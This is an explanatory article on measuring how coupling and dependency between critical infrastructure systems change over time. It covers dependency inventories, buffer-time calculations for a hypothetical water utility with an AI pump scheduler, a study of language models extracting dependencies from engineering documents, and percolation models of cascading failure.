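# Measuring time-varying coupling and interdependency in critical infrastructure networks

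## What coupling and interdependency mean, and why they change

Governments use the term critical infrastructure for systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's economy or security. Ouyang (2014) observes in *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems* that the lists differ a little between countries, but most include electricity, gas and oil, water, telecommunications, transport, banking and the emergency services. These systems rely on one another. Water pumps and telephone exchanges need electricity, power stations need water, and grid operators need telecommunications to monitor their own network.

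The arrangement saves money, but it also lets failures spread. Heller (2002), in *Interdependencies in Civil Infrastructure Systems*, describes the 1998 failure of a single satellite, Galaxy 4, which disrupted radio, television, pagers and bank machines across North America. In 2001, California's electricity troubles disrupted the production and refining of fuel, and at times cut off fuel to the power plants themselves. How easily failures spread depends on how much fuel is in store, which equipment is running and who is on shift, so any measurement of this needs a date, and often a time of day.

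### One-way and two-way links

A dependency is a one-way link in which the state of one system affects the state of another, while an interdependency runs both ways. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* treats an interdependency as two dependencies, so each direction has to be examined separately. The two directions can be very different. *An Interconnectivity Framework for Analyzing and Demarcating Real-Time Operations Across Critical Infrastructures*, a study that included interviews with emergency managers and operators in the US Pacific Northwest, gives the example of a road that runs along a levee. The road depends on the levee for support every day, but the levee depends on the road only when it leaks and repair crews have to reach it.

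Published work uses these terms more loosely. Ouyang notes that researchers usually call both kinds of link "interdependency", and does the same. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) quotes a definition of dependency that covers a system that "influences or is reliant upon" another, so the term can apply to the system at either end of the link. Anyone who reuses a table of dependencies should check which direction its entries represent before using it in calculations.

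### Four classes of link

These links are usually classified as physical, cyber, geographic or logical, following Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). A Penn State World Campus course on health care systems reproduces the definitions.

Two infrastructures are physically interdependent when each needs the material output of the other. A coal-fired power station burns coal that a railway delivers, and the railway runs on electricity from the station.

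A cyber interdependency exists when a system's state depends on information that reaches it through the information infrastructure. Electricity grids are the standard example, because operators read instruments and throw switches remotely through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems. The definition requires a link in only one direction, although the word "interdependency" suggests two.

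Geographic interdependency means that one local event can change the state of several systems at once. Rinaldi and colleagues give the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under a road bridge. Traffic on the bridge does not affect the messages in the cable, but an explosion would hit all three. This is not a dependency by the definition given above, and Lewis and Petit accept that the class describes collocation rather than a working connection. The bridge belongs in the records as a shared hazard, because an arrow on the map from the road to the cable would show a dependency that does not exist.

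The logical class covers all remaining links, mostly those that work through human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads become congested. Petit and Lewis, in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that the class has become a "catch-all category" for human factors, which analysts seldom include in their assessments.

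A single case can belong to more than one class. Suppose a power cut shuts down the mobile phone network, and the power company's repair crews then cannot coordinate their work. Ouyang classes this case as both physical and cyber. The phone network has lost electricity, a material input, and the power company has lost information. Rinaldi and colleagues also describe their classes as "not mutually exclusive". It is more practical to record two links, a physical one from power to phones and a cyber one from phones to power, than to choose a single label for the pair.

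Ouyang also tested five rival classifications on ten examples from six disasters, including the 1998 ice storm in Canada and the attack on the World Trade Center. Only the 2001 scheme could classify all ten. This is weaker evidence for the scheme than it seems, because its logical class takes any link that fits no other class, so the scheme could not have failed the test. Six of the ten examples fell into the logical class, the same six that a rival scheme with only functional and spatial classes could not place. The 2001 scheme is still useful because a link's class determines which data to collect: material flows for a physical link, message traffic for a cyber link, and maps for a geographic one.

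### State of operation and response to disruption

The type of link is one of six dimensions in the 2001 framework. Lewis and Petit list the other five as the operating environment (business, legal, political and so on), the type of failure, the characteristics of the infrastructure, the state of operations, and coupling and response behaviour after a disruption. State of operations and coupling matter most here because both can change from one day to the next for the same pair of systems.

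What a site depends on changes with its state of operations. A site with a backup generator doesn't need diesel on an ordinary day, but it needs diesel deliveries when the grid fails. Fraunhofer's *Mode of Operations* also describes what can happen once the tank is empty. The roads may be blocked, the phones may be down, the fuel company may have no power to fill its truck, and the driver may be impossible to find. During recovery, the site needs heavy lifting gear, air transport and food.

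The Pacific Northwest researchers call such links latent until an incident makes them manifest. A city whose water flows from the hills by gravity needs little electricity until that supply fails and it has to pump groundwater. They also describe an ice storm that cut power to four water treatment plants, which shared two generators. Staff drove to filling stations to buy whatever diesel they could find. For those days the water supply depended on roads and local filling stations, which a survey done in normal weather would not have listed. The direction of a dependency can also reverse. In California, grid managers short of supply have had to ask customers to use less electricity, so for some hours the grid depended on its users.

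Interdependencies also appear when a system is only partly degraded. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, therefore give their model power grid and water network several operating states each. Records that list a system only as "up" or "down" will miss these interdependencies.

Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one system produces a change in another, and it can vary within any of the four classes. For example, coal and gas are both physical inputs to power stations. Coal plants keep stockpiles on site, so a temporary break in deliveries rarely threatened operations (MIT Energy Initiative, 2014). Most gas plants store no gas on site, so a pipeline outage generally reduces generating capacity.

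### Perrow's tight coupling

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, gives four main marks of a tightly coupled system:

- Its processes are time-dependent and cannot wait.
- Its steps must follow a fixed order.
- Only one method reaches the goal.
- It has little slack in supplies, equipment or people.

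According to his table, buffers and substitutes tend to be available by chance in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they exist only if somebody designed them in.

Perrow used these marks to place whole industries on a chart, with nuclear power at the tight end and universities at the loose end. Critics object that this treats coupling as a property of a type of technology, when it belongs to a particular plant at a particular time. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous equipment for years with very few accidents, have watched staff rearrange the work as pressure rises, bringing in extra people and handing decisions to whoever is closest to the problem. Coupling can also tighten unnoticed as managers trim stocks and crews a little each year. Perrow himself thought that better organisation and technical fixes had loosened air traffic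 control, which is hard to reconcile with treating positions on the chart as permanent.

Despite the objection, the four marks still work well enough as a list of questions for measuring coupling, if the answers are dated. However, they do not yield a number, and they combine properties that can change independently. Little slack mostly affects how soon trouble arrives, while having only one method affects how bad it is.

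### Four things a measurer can mean by coupling

A hypothetical water utility illustrates the differences. Electric pumps powered by one substation lift treated river water to a hilltop tank, which supplies the town by gravity. A telecom link carries the tank's level to a control room and the operators' start and stop commands back to the pumps. The pumps therefore have a physical dependency on the grid and a cyber dependency on the telecom company, which itself needs electricity. Neither the grid nor the telecom company depends on the utility, so there is no interdependency yet.

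Someone who says the utility is "coupled" to the grid could be referring to any of four facts. The first is that a link exists. The second is the link's strength, which for this utility might be the share of normal supply that the town would lose in a long power cut. The third is its speed, meaning the delay before the town notices the cut. The fourth is that two systems depend on the same support, such as a substation that feeds both the pumps and the telephone exchange. The table starts from one set of invented figures and changes one fact at a time.

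| Change | Outside suppliers of pump control and power | Supply lost in a long power cut | Delay before shortage | Pumps and telephone exchange share a substation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Grid, telecom | 100% | 12 hours | No |
| Utility connects a weather forecast to its pump timetable | Grid, telecom, forecaster | 100% | 12 hours | No |
| Utility repairs its own old spring main, for use once the tank is empty | Grid, telecom | 60% | 12 hours | No |
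| Half the tank goes out of use for cleaning | Grid, telecom | 100% | 6 hours | No |
| Telecom company moves its exchange to the pumps' substation | Grid, telecom | 100% | 12 hours | Yes |

Few real changes affect only one of these properties. A diesel generator big enough to run some of the pumps, for example, would make the tank empty more slowly and reduce the final loss, changing both speed and strength. A link that does not exist has no strength or speed to measure, but existence still needs its own column because a link can be on the map for years with no visible effect.

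The change in the substation row is the easiest to overlook, because no link between the exchange and the pumps has changed and the utility may never hear of the move. Yet one fault can now stop the pumps and also leave the control room unable to monitor them. This is common-mode coupling, in which two systems fail or act together because both rely on a third. It is best kept separate from plain coupling, which covers strength and speed, and from dependency, which covers whether a link exists. An operator can do very little with a report that coupling "rose" unless it specifies which of these changed, since a bigger tank would help with speed but not with the shared substation.

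### The same utility with an AI pump scheduler

Now the utility adds a scheduler, a learned model that uses forecasts of demand, weather and electricity prices to set the hours when the pumps run. The scheduler is an AI controller, meaning a learned model whose output sets, or in practice determines, an action in an infrastructure system. Often the model only recommends a schedule and a person approves it, but it is still an AI controller if the operators approve nearly everything. A learned model that forecasts demand for a fixed pumping rule also counts if the forecast determines the pump hours.

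Utilities tied their pumps to power prices well before this. Heller describes a system at Colorado Springs Utilities that weighed time-of-day prices when it chose which pumps to run, which water to draw and whether to use hydropower or sell it, with estimated benefits of more than $500,000 a year. Engineers can read the rule that connects price to pumping in a conventional system of that kind, but a learned model stores the rule in its parameters, and retraining can change it.

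Over minutes and hours, the scheduler changes how long the town's water would last if the pumps lost power. Under the old routine, the operators kept the tank nearly full all day. The scheduler fills it overnight on cheap power and lets it fall through the expensive hours, so at seven in the evening it may hold four hours' supply instead of close to twelve. This shortens the buffer time, the period for which a system keeps working acceptably after losing a supplier. The buffer shrinks during the evening peak, when prices are high and the grid has the least spare capacity. A price spike, or a false price from a faulty feed, can now also stop the pumps while the power supply is working normally. This dependency is cyber because the link carries information, and logical because the scheduler responds to it for commercial reasons.

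Seasons change both the strength of the links and the available fallbacks. In a dry summer, demand rises and the spring main yields less, so the town would lose more of its supply in a long power cut than in the same cut in April. Winter storms bring down lines and block the roads used for diesel deliveries. A scheduler trained mostly on mild months may also behave differently in a heatwave, and the utility could easily mistake that for an effect of the weather on the grid.

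Over years, some of the largest changes happen outside the utility, for example in how its electricity is generated. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reported in its *2013 Special Reliability Assessment* (2013) that gas had grown from 17 to 25 percent of US power generation in a decade, and that gas, unlike coal, is hard to store on site. A water utility that bought the same amount of power from the same company throughout that decade could therefore have become more exposed to pipeline faults. Lewis and Petit call a link that reaches a user through its supplier a second-order dependency.

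Using the scheduler could also change coupling slowly in other ways. When power and backup both fail, water operators go back to manual control where they can, according to the Pacific Northwest researchers, but one manager told them that many staff lack the skill to judge a reservoir's level from a pressure reading. If the scheduler runs the pumps for ten years, that skill will probably become rarer, leaving the utility with one way to run its system instead of two, which Perrow counts as a sign of tight coupling. Neighbouring utilities may also buy the same scheduler, so that their pumps start and stop together on the same forecast. If the grid operator begins to count on those pumps switching off at peak times, the grid will depend on the water utilities too, and the one-way link will become an interdependency.

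Most of these changes are documented, for example in a contract for the exchange's new supply or a work order for the tank, but retraining may leave no record that the utility would think to check. After the supplier updates the model, the tank can be at a different level the next evening even though the pumps and wires haven't changed.

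## Recording dependencies and how long a user can last without a supplier

A utility will notice a change in dependence only if it has a record of the old level. That record is usually a dependency inventory, a dated list of suppliers and users that shows how heavily each user relies on each supplier and how long it could manage without that supplier. Drawing an arrow from each supplier to each of its users turns the list into a dependency graph, the starting point for models of collapse. The arrows show only that links exist, so tracking change also requires the inventory's figures on how heavily users rely on suppliers and how long they could last without them.

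### Setting the boundary and the size of unit

Lewis and Petit of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, begin by asking the people who will use the results what decisions they have to make. The answers determine which region to study, which types of link to record and which assets matter most. A study of water treatment can often stay within one municipality, because municipalities usually run the plants, but a study of transmission lines has to cover a much larger area.

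An inventory also needs a limit on how far to follow each chain of suppliers. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, stop after five links. They cite statistics on media-reported failures, which rarely reached infrastructure four or five steps from where they began. Media reports probably undercount distant effects, since a small factory running short of steam does not make the news. Even so, most utilities can't trace five links, and a first inventory could reasonably stop at the direct suppliers and the power and communications those suppliers need.

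A node on the graph can be a company, a site or a single substation. If the whole water utility is one node and the whole grid another, the graph can't show that the pumps and the telephone exchange share a substation. A workable rule is to split a site into separate nodes wherever one part could lose a supplier while another keeps it.

Mapping dependencies between smaller units takes more computing and staff time. Stergiopoulos and colleagues' software took about 20 minutes to trace the dependency chains among 1,000 nodes with one to three links each, and 332 minutes when each node had four or five. They estimated that a time-based analysis would take ten times as long. But staff time is usually the tighter limit. Lewis and Petit estimate that collecting details of backups and direct suppliers takes a few weeks if the owners already cooperate, and that modelling second- and third-order effects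 takes a small team months to years.

### What to record for each link

Dependencies show up in bills, supply contracts, network drawings, old incident reports and conversations with shift staff. Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* sorts them into upstream dependencies (what a site needs from others), internal dependencies (what one part of the site needs from another) and downstream dependencies (who needs the site). Internal dependencies are easy to overlook, and a learned scheduler would first appear among them, supplying the pumps with start and stop times.

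Lewis and Petit describe how Argonne's team recorded dependencies in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Over five months, the team interviewed local officials, companies and infrastructure operators, and entered each link as a row that paired a user with an asset. Their sample table pairs one hypothetical user with assets such as a substation, a water pump station, a cell tower and a seaport, and gives each asset's type, name, coordinates and a criticality of low, medium or high. This is enough to decide what to repair first, but the criticality rating is too coarse to track coupling, because a link can stay at "high" while the time the user could last without the asset halves.

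An inventory for that purpose needs these entries for each link:

- **Direction**, from supplier to user. An interdependency takes two rows.
- **Class**: physical, cyber or logical. Geographic entries belong on a separate list of shared hazards.
- **Share of need supplied**, meaning how much of the user's normal requirement arrives through this link. A factory that buys 60 percent of its water from the city and pumps the rest from a well would enter 60 percent.
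- **Buffer time**, with the conditions under which it holds.
- **Recovery time**, from the supplier's return to the user's full recovery.
- **Date last checked**, and whether someone measured the figures, tested them or only asked.

Here is how part of the hypothetical water utility's inventory might look, with invented figures. The scheduler went into service in June.

| Supplier → user | Class | Share of need | Buffer time | Recovery time | Last checked |
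|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation → river pumps | Physical | 100% of power | 9 hours | 18 hours | 2 March, from drawings and flow meter |
| Telecom company → pump controls | Cyber | 100% of remote commands | 9 hours if the pumps are off | Minutes | 2 March, operator's estimate |
| Price feed → scheduler | Cyber | 100% of price data | 24 hours, using yesterday's prices | Minutes | 10 June, supplier's manual |
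| Electricity market → pump hours | Logical | Sets all pump hours | None | Until the price falls | Not yet assessed |

### What surveyors ask

Most owners have never written these figures down, so assessors have to ask for them. In the United States, advisers from the Department of Homeland Security have used a standard questionnaire since 2009, and Argonne helps to check and score the answers. According to the *Resilience Measurement Index*, a visit usually takes about four hours, or up to two days at a large site. The advisers meet the managers of operations, utilities and cyber security and ask about eight resources: electricity, natural gas, communications, information technology, transport, critical products such as chemicals and fuel, water, and wastewater. The department also runs regional studies. Collecting and analysing the data for one typically takes a year, according to Breor's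 *Assessing Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* (2018). The department had completed more than 80 of these studies by 2018.

*Critical Infrastructure Dependencies*, by Petit and Phillips, asks how long a site could go without each resource before suffering a severe impact (its buffer time), what percentage of its operations it could maintain with and without its backup, and whether any outside rule would force it to close. Such a rule can close a site well before the lost supply would. An office might run for days without mains water, but if the fire code requires evacuation when the water fails, its buffer time is close to zero.

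Together the answers make a dependency curve, which plots the site's remaining operations against the time since the supply failed. For example, a factory might have a generator that supports half its production and enough fuel for three days. Its curve drops to 50 percent when the grid fails, stays there for three days and then drops to whatever the factory can produce without power. Its buffer time is three days if half production is acceptable and zero if it isn't, so the inventory has to state the acceptable level of operation as well as the hours.

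Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* (2016) analyses 3,174 of these surveys, carried out between 2011 and 2014. Operators reported that their backup generators could run on the fuel already on site for a median of 72 hours and a mean of about 490. Much of the gap comes from natural gas generators, because the surveyors entered "indefinitely" as 365 days. A gas generator doesn't have a year of fuel on site, though. It replaces a dependency on the grid with one on the pipeline, which should have its own row.

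A third of the generators could not keep their facilities working. About 27 percent were there for life safety (exit lights, alarms and doors), and another 6 percent only allowed an orderly shutdown. Recording "generator, 72 hours" for these sites would wrongly suggest that they could continue their main work for 72 hours without outside power.

The 72 hours also matter for a whole region. Petit and Phillips point out that emergency plans tend to be alike, with three or four days of generator fuel and an agreement for priority refuelling. After a widespread blackout, many sites would therefore request diesel at around the same time. Each site's entry may be correct, but nobody will foresee the shortage without comparing entries across sites.

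### The tank, before and after the scheduler

For a user with a store of something, buffer time is a division:

$$\text{buffer time} = \frac{\text{usable stock}}{\text{rate of use} - \text{rate of remaining supply}}$$

The twelve hours used so far for the hypothetical utility's tank is the sort of round figure a manager gives from memory. Suppose the survey team checks it against the drawings, which show 1,800 cubic metres of usable water, and the flow meter, which shows the town drawing 200 cubic metres an hour in the evening. With the pumps stopped and no other inflow, the full tank lasts 1,800 ÷ 200 = 9 hours, which is the figure in the inventory.

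Once the scheduler takes over in June, the tank holds only 800 cubic metres by seven in the evening, enough for 800 ÷ 200 = 4 hours. The substation still feeds the pumps, which still feed the tank, and the share of need supplied is still 100 percent. Comparing the March and June graphs would show no difference in the link from grid to pumps, although the buffer time has more than halved.

The accuracy of the result depends on the figures used. If the fire service requires the utility to hold back 300 cubic metres, the remaining 500 will last the town two and a half hours. Demand also changes during an outage. If the town's use drops to 100 cubic metres an hour at ten at night, the full 800 cubic metres will last until midnight, an hour longer than simple division gives. A generator able to pump 100 cubic metres an hour would extend the four hours to eight, if its diesel lasted that long.

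Recovery time also needs to be recorded carefully, because service can return before the buffer is full again. If the pumps can deliver 300 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 200, the tank gains 100 an hour. The town has water again soon after the power returns, but an empty tank takes 18 hours to fill. If the power fails again during those hours, the town will have less than its recorded buffer.

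Most utilities can track buffer time without another survey, because the control system already logs the tank's level and outflow, and a short script can calculate buffer time from these every hour. The daily minimum and the time it occurs are probably the most useful figures to keep. The average can obscure a low minimum, since the scheduler may leave the tank fuller than before at six in the morning, which raises the average.

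The pumps in this example have no generator, which is realistic. The US National Academies note that water pumps sometimes lack one because they are so large, and that a power cut of more than a few hours can drain the tanks they fill.

### How impact grows along a chain

Buffer time describes a single link. Stergiopoulos and colleagues try to estimate how damage builds up along several. They attach four estimates to each link: the likelihood $L$ that a failure of the supplier spreads to the user, the worst impact $I$ on a scale from 1 to 9, the time $T$ at which the worst arrives, and whether the impact grows slowly, linearly or rapidly. Time runs in ten steps, of which the first six are 15 minutes, 1 hour, 3 hours, 12 hours, 24 hours and 48 hours. The last stands for more than four weeks. Until step $T$, the impact at step $t$ is:

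$$I(t) = \begin{cases} I^{\,t/T} & \text{slow} \\ I \cdot t/T & \text{linear} \\ I \cdot \log_T t & \text{rapid} \end{cases}$$

After that it stays at $I$ unless someone intervenes. The software then adjusts the values with fuzzy logic, which calculates with overlapping categories such as "low" and "medium", and takes the highest value the categories allow.

For a link that reaches its maximum impact of 9 after 12 hours (step 4), the formulas give an impact at three hours of 5.2 for slow growth, 6.8 for linear and 7.1 for rapid. Linear growth is linear in steps, not hours, so the link reaches half its maximum impact after one hour. At 15 minutes, the rapid formula gives zero, less than the other two, while the paper's own lookup table has 4. Readers reproducing the results should use the published tables instead of the formula.

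For a chain, the method adds up the impacts, each multiplied by the likelihood that the failure gets that far:

$$R(t) = L_1 I_1(t) + L_1 L_2 I_2(t) + L_1 L_2 L_3 I_3(t) + \dots$$

The paper's main example is the California blackout, in which a failed substation disrupted gas production, which reduced steam injection and, in turn, oil recovery. The three links have likelihoods of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.70 and worst impacts of 8, 6 and 6, so the chain's total score is 7.20 + 3.51 + 2.46 = 13.17, the highest in the network. More than half of this comes from the first link, because the likelihoods are multiplied along the chain and later links count for less. Each extra link adds to the score, so a chain always scores higher than any shorter chain it starts with.

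The ranking of the chains also changes with time. About 12 hours after the failure, the most critical chain becomes the one that runs from the substation through fuel pipelines to airports and airlines, because the pipelines suffer their worst impact after 12 hours and gas production only after 24. The method's main attraction is that it shows this change, which a static score would miss. But without the fuzzy adjustment, the two chains score about 10.0 and 9.9. Stergiopoulos and colleagues had no access to real risk assessments and chose the inputs themselves for demonstration, so spending decisions shouldn't rest on a difference of a tenth of a point.

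The method has a more basic difficulty with stored supplies. Its curves all start to rise as soon as the first supplier fails, and it evaluates every link in the chain at the same time $t$. But customers of a water tank notice nothing for hours before they lose their supply, and the buffers of users further down the chain start to run down only after that.

Suppose the town's hospital has its own six-hour tank. If the substation fails at 7 p.m. with the town's tank full, the mains run dry at 4 a.m. and the hospital runs out of water at 10 a.m. With the scheduler in charge, the mains run dry at 11 p.m. and the hospital runs out at 5 a.m., five hours earlier, although its inventory still correctly lists a six-hour tank. For chains like this, adding up the buffer times gives a better answer than the growth curves, which suit effects that build gradually, such as a backlog of flights.

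### Extracting dependencies with language models

Much of the information an inventory needs is already in engineering reports, manuals and system plans that people rarely have time to reread. *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling* (Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of it language models could recover from nine documents, each covering a different gas, water or electricity project. Six of the documents were real, such as a user manual for the control system in Iqaluit, Canada, and three described synthetic companies.

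Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3-12B and Mistral-7B, three open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters), read the documents separately. Each listed the components, then the dependencies between them, citing a passage for each entry. The pipeline checked whether the passage supported the entry, merged different names for the same component, and kept a dependency only if it could match both ends to components on the merged list. The researchers had also drawn up a reference list from their own reading of the documents, and they scored the pipeline's output against it before any human corrected that output.

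| | Components | Directed dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| In the human reference list | 284 | 102 |
| Proposed by the three models | 5,269 | 3,215 |
| Left after checking and merging | 4,068 | 221 |
| Of those, found by more than one model | 21.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the reference list recovered (recall) | 69.4% | 3.9% |

The models recovered four of the 102 dependencies (3.9 percent) when only the two components and the direction had to match. When the type of relationship also had to match, they recovered one (1.0 percent).

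Most of the loss occurred when the pipeline tried to match both ends of each dependency to listed components. It could do this automatically for only 403 of the 1,502 dependencies that the cited text supported. The models might use different names for the same component in the component list and the dependency list, and the pipeline is designed not to guess. The checking step also found the direction ambiguous for about half of all the proposed dependencies. Direction errors are serious because a reversed dependency makes a simulated failure spread the wrong way.

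A prediction had to match a listed name almost exactly, so "waste water treatment plant" did not count as "wastewater treatment plant", and the reference list left out anything ambiguous. Some entries scored as wrong may therefore well be right. The models are also tiny by 2026 standards, and Mistral-7B dates from 2023. Nurjahan and colleagues did not test a simpler method or a larger model, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models could recover. They chose open-weight models partly because utilities can run them on their own computers and keep sensitive network details on site.

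The models' results overlapped so little that accepting only dependencies most models found, a common safeguard, would have discarded 215 of the 221. Nurjahan and colleagues instead keep entries that only one model found and show a human reviewer how many models support each one. Agreement would be weak evidence anyway, since three models reading the same sentence still rely on one source.

The reviewer therefore does much of the work. The software presents the components first, then the dependencies, and the reviewer can accept, change, merge or reject each one. A dependency enters the final graph only if the reviewer has kept both of the components it connects. This should remove false dependencies, but missing ones are harder to fix. Some may be among the 1,099 that the pipeline set aside because it couldn't resolve one of the components, and a patient reviewer might recover them. The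 study did not measure how much review improves the graph or how long it takes. On present evidence, models of this size can draft a list of components, but the reviewer would have to read about 14 names for every one on the reference list, and engineers would still have to supply the dependencies.

### How inventories go wrong

Logical links are the most likely to be missing. The US survey covers eight resources that a site buys or uses, but not a price that determines when the pumps run. Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies* lists what a surveyor would have to collect, including staffing needs, budgets, internal and external rules, training and partnerships. Few of these appear on an engineering drawing. For an automated controller, a quicker way to find logical links is to list every input the model receives and work out what the pumps would do if that input were wrong,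 late or absent.

A stale entry is more dangerous than a gap because it looks complete. Stergiopoulos and colleagues chose database software that copes poorly with frequent changes, on the grounds that infrastructure dependencies "do not change frequently". That is a fair assumption about which assets depend on which, but how long a user can last without a supplier can change within months, as the tank example shows. The substation entry was correct on 2 March and out of date by the end of June, and an annual review could have left it uncorrected for another eight months. It makes more sense to reopen a row whenever something it relies on changes, such as a contract, a season or the version of the scheduler's model.

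Backup that nobody has tested is a third weakness. In Rome in 2004, a pipe supplying the cooling plant at a major telecommunications site broke and flooded it. The main power failed, the water kept the generators from starting, and the batteries were damaged, although any survey before the flood would have listed both as backup. Fiumicino airport had to close check-in, and the city's power distributor could no longer monitor or control its network remotely.

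Argonne's 72-hour median also comes from operators' own reports. The survey answers go through six rounds of checking for blanks and inconsistencies, but none of these rounds includes a test with mains power cut off. Running the generator at full load for several hours would show whether it starts and how fast it burns fuel. The inventory should keep reported and tested figures in separate columns.

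Owners also withhold information, because a good inventory lists weak points that could help attackers or embarrass the owner in front of customers or regulators. The US surveys are voluntary, and owners can ask the government to protect what they disclose, but sites that agree to a visit may be better prepared than those that refuse. Lewis and Petit call access to data the major challenge for any study that models whole systems. Stergiopoulos and colleagues think a single owner is highly unlikely to get real data about the others, and conclude that only a body such as a regulator or a sector coordinator could apply their method.

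Neighbouring utilities can still check a good deal without exchanging diagrams. The water utility only needs the power company to tell it how long a typical repair takes and whether the pumps are on the priority list for restoration. The National Academies describe priority restoration as the usual arrangement for large pumps without generators. If the water utility's inventory assumes that its pumps have priority, somebody should ask the power company whether they are on its list.

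## Calculating collapse from a dependency network

A dependency inventory shows which systems rely on which, but not how much would stop working if a storm destroyed a tenth of a region's substations. Percolation models offer the simplest way to calculate that. They need little more than a dependency graph and the dependent fraction q, the share of nodes in one network that fail if their partner in the other network fails. Because q can rise as automation spreads, it looks like a natural index of coupling. But the models ignore how electricity flows, and engineers who include those flows have sometimes reached the opposite conclusion about whether coupling is dangerous.

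### Percolation on one network

A percolation model of a power grid represents substations joined by power lines. Some substations fail at random, along with their lines, and the network breaks into pieces. The model treats only the largest piece, the giant component, as still working.

The usual test case is a random network, in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link. Its average degree, a, is the average number of links per node. Suppose a share p of the nodes survives the initial failure. Each survivor then has ap surviving neighbours on average, and it is stranded if none of them belongs to the giant component. If f is the chance that a survivor is stranded, then

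$$f = e^{-ap(1-f)}$$

and the giant component holds p(1 − f) of the original nodes.

The equation can be solved by trial and error. If the average degree is 3 and half the nodes fail, f is 0.417, so the giant component holds 0.5 × 0.583, or 29 percent of the network. If 65 percent fail, it holds about 3 percent. The giant component shrinks smoothly as more nodes fail and vanishes when p falls to 1/a, which here means losing two thirds of the nodes. Physicists call this gradual collapse a continuous, or second-order, transition.

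### The back-and-forth cascade

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, coupled two such networks, A and B. Their illustration was a set of power stations and the computers that control them. Each node relies on one partner in the other network, and the partner relies on it. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. A share 1 − p of A's nodes fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
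2. A breaks into pieces. Nodes outside its giant component stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. B's links run differently from A's, so B breaks in different places. Nodes outside B's giant component stop, and so do their partners in A.
4. A breaks again, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until a round strands nobody.

For two random networks with the same average degree a, part of the system survives only if p is at least 2.4554/a, and just before the collapse that part still holds 1.2564/a of the nodes. With an average degree of 3, these values are 0.818 and 0.42. Losing slightly more than 18 percent of A's nodes therefore destroys both networks, although either one alone could lose up to 67 percent of its nodes before collapsing. The surviving part drops abruptly from 42 percent of the nodes to none.

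A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well because the hubs hold it together. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs have the opposite effect when networks depend on each other, making the networks more fragile. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node is cut off.

### Partial dependence

Real networks are rarely so tightly bound, since some substations have staff on site and some telephone exchanges have generators. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only a share q_A of A's nodes depend on B, and a share q_B of B's nodes depend on A. If a and b are the average degrees and the initial failure strikes only A, the system settles where four equations hold at once:

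$$\begin{aligned} x &= p\,(1 - q_A f_B) \\ y &= q_B\,p\,(1 - f_A) + (1 - q_B) \\ f_A &= e^{-a x (1 - f_A)} \\ f_B &= e^{-b y (1 - f_B)} \end{aligned}$$

Here x and y are the shares of A and B still standing before subtracting stranded nodes, and f_A and f_B are the chances that a standing node in each network is stranded. In the first equation, a node in A that survived the initial failure is lost if it depends on B (chance q_A) and its partner there is stranded (chance f_B). The partner cannot have failed for lack of supply from A, because the node in question is its supplier. In the second equation, the nodes of B still standing are those whose partner in A survived the initial failure and isn't stranded, plus those that don't depend on A. The last two equations apply the single-network equation to each network. At the end of the cascade, the giant components contain x(1 − f_A) of A and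 y(1 − f_B) of B.

The collapse is abrupt when q_A and q_B are large and gradual when they are small, though failures still pass back and forth between the networks during a gradual collapse. Parshani and colleagues checked the equations against simulated networks of 800,000 nodes each and found excellent agreement.

### A worked example

Let A be a grid's substations and B the communication nodes that serve them, both random networks with an average degree of 3. Every communication node needs power, so q_B = 1. The share q of substations that cannot run without communications rises over the years as remote control replaces local staff.

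With these values the four equations reduce to one. It gives the share of A that must survive for B to keep a giant component of size B:

$$p = \frac{B}{(1 - e^{-3B})(1 - e^{-m})}, \qquad m = \frac{3B\,(1 - q\,e^{-3B})}{1 - e^{-3B}}$$

The threshold can be found in a spreadsheet by choosing q, calculating p for values of B from just above zero to 0.9, and taking the smallest p. For q = 0.5 and B = 0.23, the term e^(−0.69) is 0.502 and m is 0.69 × 0.749 / 0.498 = 1.04, so p = 0.23 / (0.498 × 0.646) = 0.715. B = 0.1 and B = 0.4 both give 0.746, so 0.715 is the minimum. If less than 71.5 percent of A survives, no positive value of B satisfies the equations, and B falls from 23 percent to zero.

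For small q, the lowest p lies at B = 0, so B's giant component can shrink to zero and the collapse is gradual. The formula then simplifies to p = 1 / [3(1 − e^(−(1−q)))]. The collapse changes from gradual to abrupt at q = 0.208, where ln(2 + q) = 1 − q. Parshani and colleagues derived the same value, which doesn't depend on the average degree as long as q_B = 1.

| Year (invented) | Dependent fraction of A (q) | Share of A that must survive | B's giant component at the threshold | B's giant component if 25% of A fails |
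|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.527 | 0 (gradual) | 50% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.582 | 0 (gradual) | 48% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.715 | 23% (abrupt) | 41% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.818 | 42% (abrupt) | 0 |

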